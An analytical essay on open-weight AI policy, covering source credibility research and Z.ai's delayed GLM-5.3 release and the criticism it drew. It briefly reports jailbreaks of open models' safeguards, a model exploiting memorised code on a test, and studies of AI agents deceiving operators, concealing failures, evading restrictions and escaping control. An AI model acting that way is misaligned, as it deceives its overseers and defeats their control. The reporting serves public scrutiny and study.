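Readers need not trust Amodei to accept his claim that nobody can recall or reliably safeguard open weights. The letter's signatories concede that open weights can't be recalled, and Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless".

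The two sides disagree about the implications. The signatories have a real example in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face. Sacks also cited a developer who said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after American models refused, but SiliconANGLE points out that this is one user's claim, not a benchmark result. Biology has no comparably quick fixes, so one could consistently accept the letter's argument about hacking and Amodei's about pandemics.

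The Stimson Center objects to restrictions on open models, and its objection would hold even if Amodei were entirely right about the danger. The Center argues that restrictions gain only a little time, because open models trail closed ones by months, and that governments should spend that time strengthening computer systems. It also thinks restrictions give a few companies and agencies too much power, though it adds that Anthropic's intentions were probably good. Insults about motive have no bearing on these arguments.

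### Do listeners discount it?

It is reasonable to discount a warning somewhat when the speaker benefits from giving it. A warning is most informative when the speaker would have preferred not to give it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model is dangerous. A company that competes with the model would warn about it 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the developer's estimate only to 27%. A neutral laboratory would warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate to 69%. A company that profits from open weights would warn only 30% of the time if the model were dangerous and 2% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate to 79%.

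Psychologists have found that real listeners behave roughly like this. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and varied the supposed source. On balance, about 23% moved towards the article's view when the source was trustworthy, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, compared with 7% when it was untrustworthy, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument better than its source. A warning that people dismiss at first may therefore still have some effect.

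Speakers gain credibility by arguing against their own interest. Elaine Walster and colleagues showed in 1966 that a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. In a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly and colleagues, listeners found an attack on a polluting company more convincing when they believed the speaker was friendly to business. In 2018, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that corrections of false beliefs about climate change worked best when they came from Republican politicians, whose party had the most reason to stay quiet.

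Experts can distrust a study too much because of who funded it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 doctors in 2012 to judge descriptions of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when its maker had funded the trial as when a public institute had, and they discounted rigorous trials as well as poor ones. An AI developer who rejects a careful safety test because Anthropic paid for it would be making the same mistake.

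Laypeople may discount advice from interested parties too little. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the participants did not correct for it enough. A firm's disclosure that it sells closed models is therefore a poor remedy for bias.

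Polls do not show directly whether people believe AI companies' warnings. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But people who distrust a company's conduct may still believe the company when it admits that its product is dangerous. Surveys of programmers, such as Stack Overflow's, have mostly measured trust in the answers AI tools give.

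The most relevant survey dates from 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents put the most trust in international and scientific organizations. They trusted most Western technology companies less, and Facebook, Chinese companies and national militaries least. The survey covered published researchers, not hobbyists, and they answered before the dispute over open weights became so bitter.

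### Who might be believed

The experiments suggest that developers of open models would pay most attention to one another, much as jihadists found critics from their own movement hardest to dismiss. A warning from Thinking Machines or EleutherAI would be hard to dismiss as an attack on open weights. But these organizations have little reason to warn about a competitor's model, because the government might respond with rules that also apply to their own models.

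Scientific bodies and government testers have less to lose. Britain's AI Security Institute could test an open and a closed model by the same method and publish both results. American agencies would find it harder to look neutral. The Stimson Center notes that the export controls on Anthropic's models followed a public quarrel over the military's use of Claude, which led people to wonder whether the government was using safety to punish the company.

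People who have given something up are also persuasive, though a critic determined to find a hidden interest can nearly always find one. Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic in September 2026, reportedly before his shares vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, treats even this as part of a campaign, because a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon.

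Companies could make their own warnings more credible by giving something up. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, including against distillation. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes that companies claiming the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators have judged them safe. If a company agreed to this and then warned about a particular model, critics could no longer dismiss the company as opposed to open weights in general.

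Doubters can sometimes check a warning about an open model for themselves. Mindgard, an AI security company that profits from fear of insecure AI, told CBS News that it took a week of prompting to get Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for bombs and nerve agents. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to repeat this. Others can also test the weights of GLM-5.3, a competitor's model that Anthropic has reported on. But for biological weapons, the details that would convince a doubter might also help an attacker, so the public has to take someone's word about the danger where a mistake would do the most harm.

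## Z.ai's GLM-5.3: do these norms reach Chinese developers?

Chinese laboratories make many of the strongest open-weight models, so a norm against dangerous releases would achieve little if it applied only in the West. In August 2026 one of these laboratories, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), held back a model's weights for about two weeks, citing safety. Z.ai had made the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack.

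### Two weeks in August

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Customers could use it on the company's servers but not yet download it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Selected security partners would get access in controlled environments.

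Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not set out to more than double the previous model's score at exploiting them.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He is well placed to know, but his employer promotes AI safety in China and so has reason to welcome signs of progress. In The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, he also likened the plan to a Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". Z.ai had borrowed Anthropic's idea of giving defenders a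 head start, but it meant to publish the weights afterwards. It argued that such tools should also be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few closed providers.

Z.ai faced Western criticism while it could still withhold GLM-5.3's weights. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page. Z.ai released the weights anyway. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, dates the release to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline. Other accounts mention only a two-week delay.

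Accounts of the licence also differ, partly because Z.ai published two models. The smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The full model has its own licence, which noze found nearly identical to MIT's except for one condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

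This condition does little for safety. It would apply to a large company such as Amazon or Microsoft, but not to a criminal gang or a hobbyist. The companies it covers are best able to undercut Z.ai's hosted service, so the motive may be commercial. It also does not apply to Flash, which people had downloaded about 441,000 times by 2 September, compared with 94,000 for the full model.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days. Z.ai had already conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

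### How good a hacker is it?

The table brings together the main measurements.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 84.5% | Anthropic's best, 83.8% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 54.4% | Anthropic's best, 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Complete attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
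| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a separate test | Irregular |
| Combined cyber benchmarks | – | About four months behind the US frontier | CAISI |

Z.ai's lead on CyberGym is about 11 tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which could easily be chance. The gap between 50 and 56 successes in Anthropic's test is also too small to show which model is better. Both results are compatible with the estimate from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

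GLM-5.3's test results may overstate its skill at finding security flaws. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that the model remembered from training had contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this may not distort comparisons between open and closed models much, but a model that recognizes well-known software could do worse on a company's private code.

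Open models have been catching up quickly with closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treated this result as a sign that the alarm might exceed the threat. But Anthropic's researchers soon got complete attacks from GLM-5.3 on a version of the same benchmark.

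### Anthropic's criticism and Z.ai's reply

Anthropic published its criticism on 29 September, about five weeks after Z.ai released the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards and had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the model too.

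Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* calls the result unsurprising, since altered open models are common, and adds that running this one takes an enormous amount of computing power. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in the subject, but CAISI had published similar capability findings 12 days earlier, and Irregular later reported that the officially released model had refused none of its 13 attack scenarios.

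Z.ai answered the complaint about safeguards within hours. Li Zixuan, its head of global operations, wrote on X that companies widely used its models to defend themselves. He said GLM-5.3 had helped protect 389 open-source projects by finding 4,249 vulnerabilities, TuttoTech reports. The model could have these benefits and the complaint could still be valid.

Li's figure is less persuasive as a defence of publishing the weights. On launch day, when nobody outside the company could download GLM-5.3, Z.ai already counted more than 2,400 flaws found by its GLM models. It could have kept scanning open-source projects without releasing the weights. Public weights help companies examine confidential code on their own machines, but Li's count does not measure that use. It also does not show how many of the flaws anyone had fixed, which was the weak point in Anthropic's figures.

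### What the delay achieved

The criticism did not stop the release, and Z.ai had never offered to cancel it. Anthropic's report came too late to affect GLM-5.3, but it may influence how Z.ai handles its next model.

The delay was 11 to 14 days, about a tenth of the four months by which GLM-5.3 trailed the American frontier. As a rough estimate from Commey's model, only about 7% of defenders would finish deploying their protection during a two-week head start, if deployment takes six months on average and adversaries find a substitute at the rate Commey assumes.

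The Securities Times article *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* describes three layers of protection. Z.ai screened requests to its servers, checked the intent of a task while the model was working, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The company acknowledged that only the refusal training would still work after it published the weights. Its plan to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users also depended on its own servers.

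The two weeks may have improved that last layer. According to Kumari, Anthropic's researchers found that the model refused a plainly malicious request. But the model card gives no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after it. Leaving the cyber training out of the public version would have been a more effective precaution, but Z.ai would have given up much of what made GLM-5.3 attractive to its customers.

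### Why did Z.ai wait?

Imitation of Western practice is the simplest explanation, at least for the form of the launch. Z.ai chose launch partners, promised to widen access through a "consistent and responsible process" and offered help to open-source maintainers, much as Anthropic had done in April. It also had earlier contact with Western norms. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. They were also supposed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but Z.ai missed that deadline.

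A company may copy a competitor's safety programme because it has accepted the norm, or because the programme makes its product look equally powerful. Anthropic had restricted Mythos, saying it was dangerous, so a Chinese company that announced similar precautions was also implying that its model was similarly powerful. The Chinese security firm 360 had already claimed in June that one of its products matched Mythos, without mentioning a delay.

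Chinese regulators may have mattered more than Western laboratories. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who suggested five weeks before the launch that Beijing might come to consider such models too dangerous to release, especially as open weights. Shen describes the government's dilemma between security and an open-weight strategy that had served it well. A company that expects new rules has good reason to show that it can police itself. If that motivated Z.ai's delay, it would be deterrence by punishment, since the company would be trying to avoid a restriction. No public evidence shows that a regulator asked for the delay.

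Z.ai's customers gave it another motive. On 16 September the company said that cybersecurity had become the first specialist market in which GLM-5.3 earned revenue at scale, and that 100 security organizations had built GLM models into their products and work. The Securities Times lists major Chinese security vendors, internet companies and financial institutions among them. These buyers want a model that is good at hacking and a supplier that seems responsible. The delay also gave Z.ai a short period when anyone who wanted the full model had to use its service.

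Z.ai has had to consider shareholders since it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A serious attack traced to GLM-5.3 could frighten foreign customers and lower the share price, so investors may have welcomed some caution. But they had less reason to want a long delay while Moonshot and other competitors were publishing strong models.

Finally, Z.ai may simply have been worried about the danger. That would fit its admission that the ability grew faster than expected and its candour about losing control of the weights. But a company concerned mainly with danger would probably have made the release depend on its test results. Z.ai announced an approximate release date before it had finished testing and, according to noze, published early.

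All of these motives could have contributed to the delay, and the known facts are not enough to tell them apart. If Z.ai waited again before its next release while a competitor published first, commercial convenience would be a poor explanation. If it published test results and let them determine the release date, its own concern about the risk would become a more credible motive. Any influence from foreign disapproval remains conjecture, because the one prominent criticism known to have reached Z.ai between launch and release did not lengthen the wait.

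### What Chinese developers have promised

Z.ai's delay was unusual, but Chinese developers had already made safety promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a set of safety commitments organized by China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about how they manage risk. Most Western companies make similar promises. The Chinese text did not require companies to name a level of danger at which they would stop, so a signatory could publish almost any model without clearly breaking its commitments.

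The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI filled part of that gap in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sorts models into three zones by how much they could contribute to dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Developers may deploy green-zone models routinely. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled access, and red-zone models should not be developed further or deployed until the danger has been reduced. The framework is stricter than the industry commitments, and Chinese organizations wrote it, so a laboratory cannot dismiss it as an American attempt to hold China back. But it is voluntary and depends on developers being willing to place their own models in the yellow or red zone.

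Under a framework like this, the vetted partners and monitored servers in Z.ai's launch would suit a model in the yellow zone. The other part of the launch, public weights, cannot provide controlled access, so a developer who publishes them is in effect treating the model as green.

China's binding measures on generative AI, which took effect in 2023, cover public services built on both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing for unexpected abilities. In September 2025 a government-backed standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee warns there that open models can pass their defects on to products built from them and make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. The framework offers guidance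 for managing these risks and does not forbid anyone to publish open models.

In vulnerability disclosure, a Western custom has become law in China. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have generally forbidden people who find a flaw to publish it before the vendor has a fix, and have required companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. Western researchers also wait for a fix, mostly by choice, but many object to the reporting requirement because they fear the ministry will share unpatched flaws with intelligence services. Chinese researchers who keep quiet may be doing so to obey the law, so their silence is weak evidence that they share the norm.

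### What they publish about safety

DeepSeek provided little safety information when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It added much more in a Nature paper that September, after peer reviewers asked for it. The new material compared R1's safety with that of other models and acknowledged that open weights are more exposed to misuse. Reviewers at a Western journal were able to change what a leading Chinese laboratory told the public because DeepSeek wanted to publish there. But R1 had already been out for eight months, so they could not change the release itself.

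In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that classify requests and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. Developers who build on Qwen can use it as a filter or leave it out. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 includes a short account of adversarial testing. These are real contributions, but neither company said in them what result would have led it to keep its weights private.

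CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, released that June, and found that it would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison, but that it might be harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models. Less than a month after CAISI published this assessment, Z.ai announced that it was delaying the model's successor. The criticism may have contributed to the decision, although no public evidence connects the two.

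Public scrutiny has continued. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Reuters found no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control, as some agents at American companies had. Chinese developers can fairly point to that difference when Americans criticize them.

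### Whose approval counts

The Chinese government has made openness prestigious. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for spreading AI through the economy that called for a thriving open-source community. The plan also encouraged universities to count open-source contributions when awarding student credits and assessing teachers. Foreign developers add to this prestige by downloading Chinese models in enormous numbers. Anyone who calls a release shameful is therefore contradicting both the government and these developers.

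The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its list of restricted companies in January 2025, which limits the American technology it can buy. Because the US government has already punished the company, its disapproval of a later release would hurt Zhipu less. Anthropic is also a weaker critic because it campaigns against selling advanced chips to China.

The simple rule from the first section shows where pressure would have the most effect. Suppose Western laboratories strongly disapprove of a release (a = −10), but Z.ai gives their view a weight of only 0.1, so their disapproval subtracts 1 from the total. Suppose also that the Chinese government approves of open releases (a = +5) and Z.ai gives its view a weight of 0.8, which adds 4. Doubling Western disapproval would lower the total by 1 more, while a change in the government's view to mild disapproval (a = −2) would lower it by 5.6. These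 numbers are invented, but persuading one Chinese ministry would plausibly do more than many reports from San Francisco.

Academic researchers in China care more about Western opinion, because they want to publish at international conferences. In March 2026 one of these conferences, NeurIPS, published submission rules that appeared to deny peer review and publication to organizations under a wide range of US sanctions, which would have excluded researchers from companies such as Huawei. The China Association for Science and Technology responded that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count papers from that year's conference as achievements. The organizers apologized within days, said the rules had gone further than the law required, and narrowed them.

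A conference that excludes researchers also loses its influence over them. If the rule had stood, the affected researchers would have had no reason to complete the NeurIPS safety checklist or worry about its ethics reviewers. The threatened boycott would have had the same effect on others, who would have looked to Chinese institutions for recognition. The quick reversal suggests that both sides still valued the connection. But the dispute was about sanctions, not safety, so it does not show how Chinese researchers would respond if foreign peers criticized a dangerous release.

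### Open weights in other countries

Several non-Western countries besides China have open-weight developers. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the Falcon models, Naver and LG publish models in South Korea, and the start-up Sarvam does so in India. The institute, Naver and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, signed the Seoul commitments, and Naver and G42 later published safety frameworks. Their governments wanted to host or take part in international AI summits, and the companies had commercial ties with the West, so a public commitment gave them some standing. However, the most capable open models of 2026 mostly came from elsewhere, and these developers have rarely had to choose between keeping such a commitment and releasing a model that could make them famous.

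### The parallel with He Jiankui

The reaction to He Jiankui is the best-known example of a scientific norm applied across China's border. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, supposedly to protect them from HIV. At least one foreign scientist, Matthew Porteus of Stanford University, had learned of the plan months earlier and told him not to carry it out. He went ahead anyway, apparently expecting the world to admire him eventually.

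Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui as quickly as foreign ones did, and more than 120 signed a statement calling his experiment crazy and a blow to the reputation of Chinese biomedical research. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court fined him and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

The norm may also have restrained the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov, who said in 2019 he wanted to edit embryos and produce a child. Scientists abroad objected, and Russia's health ministry said such work would be premature. No such birth has become public. The ministry's position probably mattered at least as much as the foreign criticism, because Rebrikov would have needed official permission.

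The case shows that Chinese scientists and courts will act against a Chinese researcher when they share the norm he broke. Chinese ethical guidelines had barred such pregnancies since 2003, so they did not have to adopt a foreign rule. His experiment also embarrassed China. GLM-5.3 broke no Chinese rule that anyone has identified, and it brought customers to Z.ai and prestige to China. Neither Chinese nor American AI researchers agree among themselves that publishing such a model is wrong.

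Enforcement is easier in medicine, too. An imitator of He Jiankui needs embryos, a clinic, trained staff and parents who consent, and the authorities can interfere with each of these. People who want to alter GLM-5.3 need only the files and enough computing power, and the authorities who could prosecute its developer cannot reach most of these people.
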